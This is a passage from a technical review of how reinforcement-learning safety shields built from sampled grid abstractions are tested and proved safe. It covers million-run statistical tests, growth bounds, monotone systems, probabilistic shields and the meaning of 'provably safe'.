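Such a test can easily miss rare failures. A shield that fails in one run in a million has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million runs without a violation.

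If some runs are unsafe, the confidence interval surrounds the observed share of unsafe runs. Heck and colleagues use simulation for two of their shields, for which they cannot calculate the exact probability of a violation. They simulate a million steps three times, which gives at least 60,000 episodes of 50 steps. With that many independent episodes, an observed share of 10 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about a quarter of a percentage point either side.

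A test of whole runs accounts for how misses add up within the horizon, which ε does not. It needs no assumption about how one step depends on another, because each simulated run contains that dependence. In the two-cell example, simulating the always-running agent for 51 steps would produce violations in about 39, 1 or 50 per cent of runs, depending on the version of "run", although the missed measure is 0.01 in all three versions.

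Such a test also takes far less simulation than a bound for the whole table, because it only has to cover what one agent does. A million runs of the bouncing ball, at 1,200 control periods each, take 1.2 billion simulated periods. If every run is safe, the risk per run is at most 4.6 in a million with 99 per cent confidence. Getting the same figure from Tε would take an ε of about 4×10⁻⁹ for each of the 7.2 million cell-action pairs on the finer grid. Even the formula for finding a single successor then requires about 4×10¹⁶ simulations in total.

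### A million runs per shield

Brorholt and colleagues tested each of their 2023 shields this way, over a million episodes with an agent that picks actions at random. Besides the ball and the cruise control, they built shields for two industrial systems. A boost converter raises 10 volts to 15 and must keep its output within half a volt of 15. An oil pump must keep the volume in a tank between two limits while consumption follows a 20-second pattern with random disturbances.

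| System | Cells in the grid | Points per dimension | Time to build | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 900,000 | 2 | 2 min | unsafe run found |
| Bouncing ball | 900,000 | 4, 8, 16 | 2 to 11 min | no unsafe run |
| Bouncing ball | 3.6 million | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 17 to 57 min | no unsafe run |
| Cruise control | 190,000 | 2 | 2 min | starting state classed as unsafe |
| Cruise control | 1.5 million | three settings, up to 4 | 13 to 36 min | no unsafe run |
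| Boost converter | 310,000 | 2 | 41 s | no unsafe run |
| Boost converter | 310,000 | 3, 4 | 2 to 4 min | starting state classed as unsafe |
| Boost converter | 1.7 million | 2, 3, 4 | 4 to 18 min | no unsafe run |
| Boost converter | 7 million | 2, 3, 4 | 16 to 79 min | no unsafe run |
| Oil pump | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min | starting state classed as unsafe |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 2, 3, 4 | 32 min to 5 h 23 min | no unsafe run |

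Of the 25 combinations, four gave no usable shield, 20 passed the test and one failed it. The shield that failed was for the ball and was built from four points per cell. Shields built from 16 points per cell on the same grid, or from four on the finer grid, passed. The paper does not report how many runs were unsafe, so the failure rate of the defective shield is unknown.

For the ball, the paper gives a 99 per cent confidence interval of 99.9999 to 100 per cent safe. For the other systems, the lower limit is 99.9995 per cent, which is the correct figure for a million runs without a violation. A limit of 99.9999 per cent would take more than 4.6 million such runs. Each of the 20 intervals also has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, so the confidence that they all hold is only guaranteed to be at least 80 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent would loosen the bound for each shield only from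 4.6 to 7.6 violations per million runs.

A clean test is weak evidence that a shield's table is correct, as the converter's coarsest grid shows. The game on this grid is lost with three or four points per dimension, so the complete game must be lost too, provided the simulator is accurate. The two-point shield therefore permits actions that the true table forbids, yet it completed a million runs without a violation. The shield may be safe in reality, with a grid too coarse to prove it, or it may fail too rarely or too late in a run for the test to detect.

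The model may have missed some successors even in tests where the ball never stopped bouncing. In the earlier test on uniformly drawn states, the model contained more than 99 per cent of the observed successors on these grids. If the figure during play were 99.9 per cent, a run of 1,200 steps would contain 1.2 misses on average, and a million runs would contain more than a million misses, none of which stopped the ball. This is plausible because the ball's table records only the bounce that loses the most speed. A bounce that loses less speed may end in an unrecorded cell, but it leaves the ball with more energy, which makes it easier to keep bouncing.

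The length of a run matters as much as the number of runs. A million two-minute runs of the ball cover nearly four years of play. But the paper measures the converter's cost over 120 microseconds, and if the test episodes are equally short, a million of them cover only two minutes of operation. A converter goes through more than 8,000 such periods every second. Even if each period is as safe as a test run, adding up the bound of 4.6 in a million gives a risk of up to 3.8 per cent per second, and the total reaches 100 per cent after about 26 seconds.

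Brorholt and colleagues also plotted their sampled shield for the ball on the 3.6-million-cell grid over one computed with the reachability tool JuliaReach. The JuliaReach shield needs no test, because its successor sets include every possible successor. The two shields largely agreed, and JuliaReach's was slightly stricter. This suggests that the sampled table has few serious gaps, although a plot of 3.6 million cells would not reveal a handful of wrong entries. On the 900,000-cell grid, JuliaReach could not find a shield, so the defective sampled shield could not be compared in this way.

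### Shielding before or after learning

The same paper compares using a shield from the start of training (pre-shielding) with adding it only after training (post-shielding). For each setting, Brorholt and colleagues trained ten agents and evaluated each on 1,000 runs. They set the training penalty for violations to 0, 10, 100 or 1,000.

Unshielded agents had the lowest costs when the penalty was small, but they violated safety. Among the shielded agents, those trained under the shield (pre-shielded) did better than those shielded only after training (post-shielded). In the cruise-control benchmark, the pre-shielded agent's cost was 6,912, against 10,768 for the post-shielded agent under the lowest-cost rule for replacing blocked actions. An agent trained without the shield may depend on actions that the shield later blocks, and the replacements may not suit its plan. An agent trained under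 the shield never learns to depend on those actions. In the ball benchmark, its strategy was also simpler and took less training.

These evaluations provide weaker evidence of safety than the million-run tests do, and the paper plots violations only for the unshielded agents. Even if one trained agent had no violations in 1,000 runs, its risk per run could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. Pooling 1,000 violation-free runs from each of ten agents lowers this bound to 0.03 per cent, but only for the ten agents' average risk.

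### Tests of later shields

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) makes the grid smaller by changing its coordinates. A ball in flight keeps its total energy, so on a grid of energy and velocity it stays in the same row of energy cells until it bounces or the agent hits it. The new coordinates reduce the ball's grid from 520,000 cells to 650, and the shield takes 1.3 seconds to build. For a satellite that must avoid obstacles, polar coordinates reduce the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the build time from 161 seconds to 10.

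The implementation builds on the earlier sampling method, but the paper reports no test of safety. It gives the agents' returns over 1,000 episodes without a count of violations, and its theorem assumes that the successor sets are complete. A test would have been useful because, with the same number of points per cell, the ball's new grid receives 1/800 as many simulations as the old one, and each point represents a much larger part of the state space.

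*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) presents shields for several agents at once. One of its examples is a platoon of ten cars, nine of them controlled by agents. Computing a single shield for the whole platoon was impractical, since even for three cars the computation was less than 3 per cent complete after 12 hours. Instead, each agent has its own shield, which keeps its car at a safe distance from the one in front and relies on the shield of the car behind to do the same. This shield takes 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine agents can use a copy.

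This paper uses discretized models and does not describe its shields as sampled, so its results are not evidence about sampling. The shielded platoon had no safety violations in ten repetitions, with costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. Unshielded agents violated safety in a significant share of episodes, even though they were trained with a penalty for every step in an unsafe state. The best of them had a lower cost than the best shielded agents (16,854 compared with 26,435) because its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. If the platoon's shield were built from samples, any successor state missed in sampling would be missing from all nine copies of the shield, and each car's safety would depend on its neighbour's copy as well as its own.

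Uppaal Coshy, the tool from 2025, is again a sampled method, and Brorholt and colleagues recommend statistical model checking as the way to find out whether its successor sets are accurate enough. For the ball, they first trained an agent to keep its cost low without regard for safety. It learned never to hit the ball, and all 10,000 test runs were unsafe. An agent trained under the shield hit the ball about 35 times in two minutes, and none of its 10,000 runs was unsafe. The tool gives a 99 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 0.00053 for the probability of a violation. (This is a little wider than the formula above, because the tool divides the remaining 1 per cent between the two ends of the interval.)

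They also tested shields for the boost converter, a random walk and a water tank, and found no unsafe run in 10,000 trials for any of them. The paper gives the lower limit on the probability of safety as 99.47 per cent, presumably a misprint for 99.947, the value that 10,000 safe runs give. These tests are a hundredth the size of those of 2023.

There were two further reasons to test these shields. First, the ball's grid has limits on height and velocity, and the tested shield assumes, without sampling, that every state outside them is safe. Second, the converter's grid had 136,800 cells, with three points per dimension and 20 random draws per point, whereas in 2023 three points per dimension on a grid of 310,000 cells had produced no shield. The new grid may have worked because it has a better shape, since the tool allows a different cell width in each dimension. But the random draws may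 also have missed some unfavourable outcomes, and 10,000 clean runs cannot rule this out.

The group does not appear to have published another test of a sampled shield since then, but a related experiment by others did find violations. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields from transition probabilities estimated from samples, to keep the probability of safety above a required level. One version treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, so a transition that never occurred in the data gets a probability of 0. With small and moderate samples, these shields frequently fell short of the required level, even though the agents often earned high rewards. Robust versions, which account for uncertainty in the estimates, met the required level. They reduced the reward somewhat when there were few samples, but came close to a shield built from the known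 model as the number of samples grew.

### What a clean test covers

The bound from n clean runs belongs to the combination of policy, starting states, horizon and simulator that produced them.

A random agent is a reasonable test policy if nobody knows which agent will use the shield, but it rarely carries out a long plan. With two permitted actions at every step, it has about a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a run with any given sequence of 30 choices. If only that sequence leads to a gap in the table, a million test runs have a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. An agent that earns a reward for the sequence will follow it every time, so the engineer also has to test the trained agent, and test it again after any further training.

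The third version of "run", in which x rises by 0.01 at each step, shows the effect of the starting states and the horizon. Suppose the samples missed the strip and the test runs start uniformly in [0, 0.5). An agent that always runs needs more than 50 steps to leave A from any of these states, so a test with a horizon of 50 will find no unsafe runs, however many it includes. Yet every one of them would become unsafe by step 101 if it continued. An engineer can extend the result of a short test to a longer mission only by showing that each new stretch starts the way the test runs did or is no more dangerous than they were.

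Uppaal Coshy uses the same simulator to build the table and to test it, so the test cannot reveal an error in the simulator.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some applications require failure rates far below any in these experiments. Flight-critical components of a commercial aircraft, for example, should fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes three billion missions without a failure. That is 30 billion hours, or about 3,400 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

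In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such figures for software because they would require an infeasible amount of testing. They also examined two ways around the problem. The first, reliability growth models, extrapolates from the record of failures as programmers find and correct faults, but it still requires too much testing. The second runs several separately programmed versions of the software side by side. If three versions each fail once in a thousand missions, and do so independently, all three fail together only once in a billion missions. But Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to combining several sampled shields, since shields built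 with the same simulator share its errors.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the levels of reliability one can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Even so, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating systems at its most demanding safety level, while another part of the standard states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

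Simulation would shorten the testing. The ball's simulator runs at about 10,000 times real time, so 30 billion hours would take about 340 years on one computer, or four months on a thousand. But these tests would measure only the simulator's failure rate. To claim a rate of 10⁻⁹ for the real machine, the engineer would also have to show that the simulator leaves out no failure that happens once in a billion missions. Showing that by testing would take about as many real missions as were simulated.

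### Making rare failures more common

Rare-event simulation can estimate very small failure probabilities with fewer runs than plain simulation. In plain simulation, almost every run ends without a failure and so adds almost nothing to the estimate.

In importance sampling, the engineer simulates an altered system in which failures are common and corrects for the change. Suppose a drone crashes if a normally distributed gust exceeds six standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. The engineer can draw gusts from a normal distribution centred on six standard deviations instead of zero, so that half of them cause a crash. Each crash is then weighted by the gust's probability density under the real distribution divided by its density under the altered one. For a gust z, this weight is e^(18−6z), or about 1.5×10⁻⁸ at z = 6. The average weight, with safe runs counted as 0, estimates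 the true probability. With a thousand draws, the standard error is about 8 per cent of the true probability. Plain simulation would need about 150 billion draws for the same accuracy.

Splitting divides the path to a failure into stages without changing the system. An engineer might define the stages by distance to the edge of the winning region, save the runs that come within a certain distance, and start many copies from the points they reach. If one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, nine stages reach an event with probability 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 30 per cent in the ideal case where all saved states are equally close to failure. The method does not help with a deterministic system under a deterministic policy, because each copy repeats the original run.

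Both methods work best when the engineer knows roughly how failures happen, as with strong gusts. The engineer may not know this for a gap in a sampled table. If "run" leads to B from a strip of width 10⁻⁹ somewhere in A, the neighbouring states behave normally, so the engineer has no intermediate stages to aim for and does not know which way to shift the starting points. Shifting them the wrong way can make the gap harder to hit, and the estimate may then be 0. The 3/n bound does not help in that case, because it limits the failure rate of the altered system, not that of the original.

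## Assumptions and methods that support a stronger guarantee

To show that a table is complete, the engineer has to know something about the system that more samples or test runs cannot provide. One example is a minimum transition probability p_min, but engineers rarely know one for grid cells. Other facts, such as a limit on how quickly nearby states move apart, are easier to obtain. The resulting guarantees range from sure safety down to a guarantee for a fixed number of steps.

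### Enlarging the sampled successors

Suppose that two states a distance d apart are never more than L·d apart after one control period, provided the agent takes the same action in both. Such a number L is a Lipschitz constant of the system. An engineer who knows L can build a sound abstraction from samples:

1. In each cell, place points so that every state in the cell is within a distance r of one of them.
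2. Simulate each action from each point for one control period.
3. Around each end point, draw a ball of radius L·r.
4. Record every cell that any of these balls touches.

Every state in the cell lies within r of some sample point, so its next state lies within L·r of that point's end point, and step 4 records the cell containing that next state. The model therefore contains every successor. If the simulator is accurate, an agent that starts in the winning region is surely safe under the shield, with no ε or δ in the guarantee. The points can lie on a lattice, which makes r easy to calculate. Spacing them farther apart increases r and enlarges the balls, which makes the table stricter but not unsafe. A bounded disturbance, such as wind up to a known speed, adds dimensions for the points to cover.

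In the version of the two-cell example where "run" raises x by 0.01, L is 1 if the same rise carries x from the strip into B. Ten sample points at 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 all miss the strip [0.99, 1), so the plain sampled table permits "run". With r = 0.05, the last end point, 0.96, is enlarged to the interval from 0.91 to 1.01, which reaches into B, so the enlarged table forbids "run". A single sample point at 0.5 would also be enough, because r would then be 0.5 and the interval around its end point would extend from 0.01 to 1.01.

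The method can also forbid too much. For "rest", a point at 0.5 gives the interval from 0 to 1, which touches B at 1. The table would forbid "rest" as well, and the game would be lost even though resting in A is safe. Smaller cells do not help, because each cell's ball touches the cell above it and the deletions spread down from B until no cell is left. Here the engineer can use the fact that "rest" leaves x unchanged. In other systems, an action that brings nearby states closer together has an L below 1, so its balls can stay inside the winning region.

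A jump in the dynamics invalidates the assumption. Suppose "run" adds 1 to x in the strip [0.40, 0.41) and leaves x unchanged elsewhere. Starting points just below and just above 0.40 can be arbitrarily close, but "run" takes them to points about 1 apart, so no finite L exists. Suppose an engineer nevertheless assumes L = 1, splits A at 0.5 and samples the lower half at 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.45. The resulting balls all lie between 0 and 0.5, so the table for the lower half permits "run", even though "run" leads from 0.405 to B.

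The bouncing ball has a jump of this kind. Two balls may start at almost the same height, but if one has just bounced at the end of the control period and the other is still falling, their velocities have opposite signs. An engineer can treat the motion before and after a bounce separately, but then has to know where the boundary is.

### A growth bound estimated from data

Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, estimate the enlargement from simulated runs. Their growth bound limits how far apart two runs can end if one starts at the centre of a cell without a disturbance and the other starts anywhere in the cell under any permitted disturbance. For each cell and action, they

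1. simulate the undisturbed run from the centre,
2. simulate N runs from random states in the cell with random disturbances,
3. fit a bound of the form θ₁r + θ₂, where r is the starting distance from the centre, choosing the smallest coefficients for which every sampled run satisfies the bound with a margin γ to spare, and
4. record every cell that lies within this bound, plus γ, of the end point of the undisturbed run.

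The margin lets the fitted bound cover states that nobody sampled. Suppose that some state in the cell broke the bound. Because the system has a Lipschitz constant, all states close to it would come within γ of breaking the bound. Kazemi and colleagues choose γ so that this neighbourhood has a measure of at least ε. With N large enough, the samples rule out a neighbourhood of that size with confidence 1−β, and therefore also rule out the single state that broke the bound. The required N is the smallest one for which

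Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to q−1,

where q is the number of coefficients. With q = 1 the left-hand side is (1−ε)^N, as in the calculation for finding one successor.

Here ε only controls the trade-off between the number of samples and strictness. For a one-dimensional cell of width 1, with L = 1 and no disturbance, ε = 0.01 gives a margin of 0.02 and requires 662 samples at 99 per cent confidence. Lowering ε to 0.001 reduces the margin to 0.002 and takes about ten times as many samples. The trade-off is much worse in higher dimensions. In three dimensions with a disturbance in each, the margin shrinks only with the sixth root of ε, so a margin one tenth the size takes about a million times as many samples.

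Kazemi and colleagues divide the allowed probability of error, δ, among all pairs of cells and inputs. With confidence 1−δ over the draw of the samples, the whole abstraction is then sound, so the shield makes the agent surely safe forever. They contrast this with Devonport and colleagues' guarantee, under which the abstraction may be wrong on a small part of the state space whatever samples are drawn. For the ship, a growth bound would avoid the factor of 0.9 per step that reduced the guarantee to 8 per cent after 24 steps.

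The weak point is L, which the formula for γ requires. Kazemi and colleagues estimate it by running simulations from pairs of nearby starting points and dividing the distance between each pair's end points by the distance between its starting points. They take the largest ratio in each batch of pairs, fit a distribution with an upper limit to these maxima, and use that limit as L. Their theorem assumes that L is known, so β does not cover an error in this estimate. In the example with the jump, every pair has a ratio of 1 unless an edge of the strip lies between its two points. If the points in each pair are at most 0.001 apart, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of a thousand pairs straddles an edge, in which case the engineer concludes that L is 1.

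*Scen-Opt* (2026), a toolbox manual, applies the same fit without a trusted Lipschitz constant L. It computes a growth bound for an unknown deterministic system with a preselected margin of 0.067 and β = 10⁻⁶, and reports a risk of at most 0.0103. This is an upper limit on the probability that a fresh sample violates the bound, so on its own it is another ε. The result supports a claim about every state only if the margin is large enough for the system's true Lipschitz constant.

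### Monotone systems

A system is monotone if, whenever x₁ ≤ x₂ in every coordinate and the inputs and disturbances are ordered the same way, the next state from x₁ is at most the next state from x₂. For example, if one water tank is fuller than another and receives at least as much water, it will still be at least as full a second later. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* lists traffic flow, microgrids and autonomous vehicles among the applications.

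The two extreme corners of a cell then limit all its successors. In the hot-water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, if the level is between 90 and 91 litres and the inflow valve is open, the lowest possible level after one second is 90 + 1 − 1 = 90 litres and the highest is 91 + 2 − 0 = 93 litres. Two simulations therefore replace hundreds of samples. Coogan and Arcak's *Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems with Discrete and Continuous Inputs* extends the idea to systems that can be split into increasing and decreasing parts. Each cell still needs only two evaluations, whatever the number of dimensions.

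A monotone system can have jumps, provided they go upwards. If "run" leaves x fixed below 0.99 and moves it to B from the strip above, the system has no Lipschitz constant but is still monotone, and a simulation from just below the upper corner of A ends in B. In a monotone system, the point that Uppaal Coshy places there therefore helps support a guarantee and is not just a precaution. If the strip is instead [0.40, 0.41), "run" moves 0.405 to B but leaves 0.5 where it is, which reverses their order, so the corners prove nothing. Two samples whose order is reversed refute monotonicity, but no number of samples can prove it, so the engineer has to derive it from the physics.

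*Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* does not require data from the corners of a cell. Any observed transition from a state above the whole cell, under an input at least as large, puts an upper limit on the cell's successors. Without such an observation, the model allows the cell to lead anywhere. Too little data makes the model coarse but never unsound, because observations only rule successors out.

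The resulting safety statement involves no probability, but it depends on how the engineer collected the data. Either every observation must come from a run under the largest possible disturbance, or the engineer must know a limit on how strongly disturbances affect the next state and widen the bounds accordingly. *Data-Driven Models of Monotone Systems* constructs the smallest model that contains every monotone function consistent with the data. It also shows how to calculate the limits on the disturbances from data, although those limits are then estimated rather than known. The method in *Efficient Data-Driven Abstraction of Monotone Systems with Disturbances* takes little computation, which grows only in proportion to the number of samples and the size of the partition.

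For requirements such as "never exceed this level", *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* builds a second, optimistic model from the lower corners. A controller that works in the cautious model works in the real system, and if the optimistic model has no controller, neither does the real system. An engineer who finds no controller in the cautious model can therefore sometimes find out whether the cause is the grid or the system itself.

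### Keeping the unseen probability in the model

An engineer who knows neither a Lipschitz constant nor an order can leave room in the model for what the samples missed. The simplest way is to give every cell and action an extra transition to an unsafe state with probability ε, and to divide the remaining 1−ε among the recorded successors in the worst possible way. Let V_k(C) be the probability of staying safe for k steps from cell C that the best strategy can guarantee in this model. For safe cells, V₀(C) = 1 and

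V_{k+1}(C) = max over a of (1−ε) · min over C′ in Post′(C, a) of V_k(C′).

Each step multiplies the guarantee by 1−ε, so over T steps the guarantee everywhere in the sampled winning region is the earlier bound (1−ε)^T, under the same premise. An infinite run that incurs the unseen mass at every step has no guarantee.

An interval MDP refines this by giving each transition a lower and an upper limit on its probability. An imagined adversary then chooses the worst probabilities within these limits. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021) and *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) are among the papers that obtain such limits from the scenario approach, a statistical theory of decisions based on samples. The advantage over a uniform ε is that some actions may carry no unseen risk, and an agent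 can take those actions most of the time.

Shields can exploit this difference. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives the agent a budget p, the highest probability the engineer will accept of ever reaching an unsafe state.

1. For every state s, compute an upper limit β(s) on the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. For unsafe states, β is 1.
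2. Start the agent with the budget p, which must be at least β of the starting state.
3. At every step, let the agent choose an action together with a new budget for each possible next state. No new budget may be lower than β of that state.
4. Permit the choice only if the average of the new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at most the current budget.

They prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, during or after training, is then at most p. This bound applies to each run separately, so 10,000 training runs with p = 0.01 could still include about a hundred violations. With p = 0, the shield is almost the same as Alshiekh and colleagues' shield.

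The 2025 method requires the true transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces them with intervals learned from samples and checks the budget against the worst probabilities in each interval. In the version of the two-cell example where "run" redraws x, suppose that no sampled "run" ended in B, that the upper limit for this transition is 0.01, and that the engineer knows "rest" to be safe. If the agent starts with a budget of 5 per cent, runs once and stays in A, it has 4.04 per cent left. Four more runs that stay in A reduce the budget to 3.07, 2.09, 1.10 and 0.10 per cent. A sixth run would exceed the budget, so the agent must rest from then on. Its total risk stays below 5 per cent, however long it operates, because it can run at most five times.

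If the engineer does not know that "rest" is safe, the interval for B under that action also runs from 0 to a positive value. Every action might then cause failure at every step, so the worst-case probability of eventually failing is 1, and no shield exists for any budget below 100 per cent. Samples alone cannot exclude a transition, so the paper assumes that the engineer either knows which transitions exist or has a p_min.

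With confidence 1−δ, every policy that passes through this shield then has a probability of at most p of ever violating safety. Before sampling, the total risk of a violation is at most δ + p. The experiments used a confidence of 95 per cent and between 10 and 20,000 samples per distribution. With few samples, the intervals for a Pac-Man game with slippery movement were too wide to construct a shield. Safety estimates came from only 15 evaluation episodes, so the main support for the shield is the theorem.

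Like the simulation lemma, the theorem assumes that each pair of abstract state and action has a single set of transition probabilities. This assumption suits a game board better than a grid over a continuous system.

### Sampling whole trajectories

An engineer can sample whole runs of the required length instead of bounding the risk of each step. *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo, 2022) does this for systems without inputs, and *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* (Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo, 2024) does it for systems that a controller can steer. The later paper also criticizes Devonport and colleagues for chaining one-step samples, which violates the assumptions behind their PAC bound.

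The method starts the system from randomly drawn initial states and records its cell and input at each step. It then cuts each recording into overlapping windows of a fixed length and uses these windows, instead of single cells, as the states of the finite model. Each state therefore includes some of the system's recent history. In the version of the two-cell example where x rises by 0.01, a window of one cell shows only that the system is in A. A window with 99 consecutive "runs" in A shows that x is now in the strip and that the next "run" must lead to B.

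Scenario theory then bounds the probability that a new trajectory contains a window that the sampled ones did not. The bound depends on the number of trajectories, the confidence level, and the size of the smallest subset of trajectories that would have produced the same model. If a few trajectories contain every observed window, a new one is unlikely to add another. With confidence 1−β, a new trajectory of the sampled length from a random initial state stays within the model with probability at least 1−ε. This ε applies to the whole trajectory, so the engineer doesn't multiply it by T.

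In the same version of the example, suppose the engineer samples ten trajectories of up to 50 steps in which the agent always runs. Half of all starting points lead to B within that time, so the probability that all ten trajectories miss B is about 0.1 per cent. Sampling 500 single steps of running takes about as much simulation and has a 0.7 per cent probability of missing B, which is not much worse. The advantage of trajectories is that the engineer can conclude more from them, because they already include the dependence between steps, as tests of whole episodes do.

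A shield also has to work for agents that nobody has simulated. With two actions, there are 1,024 input sequences of ten steps and about 10¹⁵ of fifty steps. An agent that sees the exact state can choose a sequence that is dangerous from that state, so it would not be enough to bound each sequence's risk separately, averaged over starting states. Statistical model checking avoids this problem only because it tests one fixed policy.

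Coppola and colleagues state that no guarantee beyond the sampled length follows directly without further knowledge of the system. For some partially known systems, they extend the guarantee to arbitrarily long horizons using limits on how quickly nearby states move apart or come together. Limiting how quickly states come together also limits how strongly the dynamics can concentrate an agent's states in the small part of a cell that the samples missed.

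### Certificates for endless runs

Sometimes a system can stay safe forever with high probability even though no state is completely free of risk. One way to prove this is to find a function V of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average:

E[ V(next state) ] ≤ V(x) for every safe state x and every permitted action.

Probability theorists call a quantity with this last property a supermartingale. Then

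Pr( the system ever becomes unsafe ) ≤ V(x₀).

This is because, if each run is stopped when it first becomes unsafe, the average of V over all runs never rises above its starting value V(x₀). After T steps, V is at least 1 on the runs that have become unsafe and at least 0 on the others, so the share of unsafe runs is at most V(x₀). This bound holds for every T, so it also holds without a time limit.

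Suppose a robot starts d metres from a cliff and moves one metre further away with probability 0.6 or one metre closer with probability 0.4 at every step. Let V = (2/3)^d. The average of V after one step is

0.6·(2/3)^(d+1) + 0.4·(2/3)^(d−1) = (2/3)^d,

so V is a valid certificate. A robot that starts 20 metres away has a probability of at most 0.03 per cent of ever falling. It is not almost surely safe, since 20 steps in the wrong direction are always possible, but it tends to drift out of danger. If a wall stopped it from moving more than 20 metres away, it would eventually fall with probability 1.

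The function β of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is a certificate of this kind for a finite MDP. In each state, some action keeps the average of β from rising. Their shield applies the same condition to the budgets, which is why the risk stays below p forever. They must ensure that β is an upper bound on the true probability, because value iteration, the usual algorithm, approaches that probability from below and may be stopped too early.

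A certificate covers only transitions that the engineer took into account. Suppose V never exceeds 1 and its average does not rise in the sampled model, but from every state a miss has a probability of up to ε. A miss can raise V by at most 1, so the true average can rise by up to ε per step and the bound becomes

Pr( unsafe by step T ) ≤ V(x₀) + Tε.

With ε = 10⁻⁶, the robot's bound for 36,000 steps is about 3.6 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from the possible misses. To recover the bound for an endless run, the engineer has to prove the condition at every state using the complete set of successors, for instance with a growth bound.

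### Repairing the table at run time

Software can also correct a shield while the system runs. After every step, a monitor compares the cell the system has reached with the recorded successors. If the cell is not among them, the software adds it, solves the game again and updates the table. A new successor can only shrink the winning region, so the software can start its deletions from the old region instead of the whole grid. In *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues combine online learning with incremental game-solving for unknown systems with random behaviour, again under continuity assumptions.

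If the system survives every miss, there can be no more misses than there were missing entries, because the repair after each miss fills one in. But it may not survive the first one. In the two-cell example, the monitor detects that "run" has led to B and correctly forbids "run" in A from then on, but the state is unsafe one step later, so the repaired table helps only other machines that share it.

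The first time the agent reaches a successor state that the sampling missed, only a backup controller already known to be safe from that state can protect it. The engineer therefore has to know, before the agent acts, that every permitted action leads to a state from which the backup works. The engineer cannot infer this from the sampled successors, because the missed state is not among them. It has to come from a sound model, though a very coarse one may be enough.

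A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at no more than 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs at most 75 metres to stop. It covers at most 3 metres in a control period of 0.1 seconds. If the agent may act freely only while the obstacle is more than 78 metres away, and the brakes take over otherwise, the car surely stops in time, even if the sampled table is missing successors. The table can then be used to keep backup interventions rare, and errors in it reduce performance but not safety. The drawback is that the agent can never drive within 78 metres of the obstacle, even where an accurate table might have allowed it.

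### Noise without a limit

All the above approaches to sure safety require bounded disturbances. Gaussian noise is unbounded and can make almost-sure safety impossible for any controller, as in the example of the drone in gusty wind.

Suppose a controller has to keep x between −6 and 6, and can move x to any value at each step before Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added. Its best strategy is to return x to 0 every time. The noise still pushes x out of the interval with a probability of about 2×10⁻⁹ per step. At ten steps a second, the probability of failure is 0.007 per cent over an hour and 46 per cent over a year, and failure is certain over an endless run. Widening the interval to ±8 reduces the risk over a year to about 4×10⁻⁷, but failure over an endless run is still certain.

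The engineer can still bound the risk by treating its two sources separately. The first step is to build a sound abstraction for disturbances of up to six standard deviations, using either a growth bound or the corners of the cells. The resulting shield keeps the agent surely safe while the noise stays within that limit. The probability that the noise exceeds the limit within T steps is at most Tε, where ε is 2×10⁻⁹ for one-dimensional noise. Unlike the ε of a sampled abstraction, this ε is the same in every state and for every agent, because the agent's actions don't affect the size of the next disturbance. The bound therefore needs no factor κ for the agent's behaviour and holds for any policy, provided that the noise model is accurate for extreme disturbances.

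## When "provably safe" is a fair description

A shield computed from a growth bound and one computed from a few lattice points may look alike, since each is a table of permitted actions. Readers should be able to tell them apart by the phrase "provably safe", and they can when authors use it in the same sense as the field's main survey.

### How the literature defines the term

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by the strength of their guarantees. Methods with soft constraints encourage the agent to act safely, for example with a penalty, but do not guarantee that it will. Methods with probabilistic guarantees restrict actions according to their risk, but may occasionally allow an unsafe one. Methods with hard guarantees allow no violation during training or operation, and the paper calls only these provably safe. Its literature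 search found 620 papers, of which 47 met the definition.

Such a method needs a check that marks each action in each state as verified or not. The check may reject actions that are in fact safe, but it must never verify an unsafe one:

verified actions ⊆ safe actions.

As in the safety game, every state to which a verified action can lead must also have a verified action of its own.

A sampled table can err in the other direction by permitting unsafe actions. It therefore doesn't meet the definition until someone shows that the samples missed nothing relevant to safety. Krasowski and colleagues classify methods that "synthesize a model from sampled data" as giving probabilistic guarantees.

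Hard guarantees depend on a model too. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be conformant, meaning it covers all of the real system's safety-relevant behavior. A sound abstraction of that system meets this condition. They write that provably safe reinforcement learning "is not applicable" when no conformant model is available.

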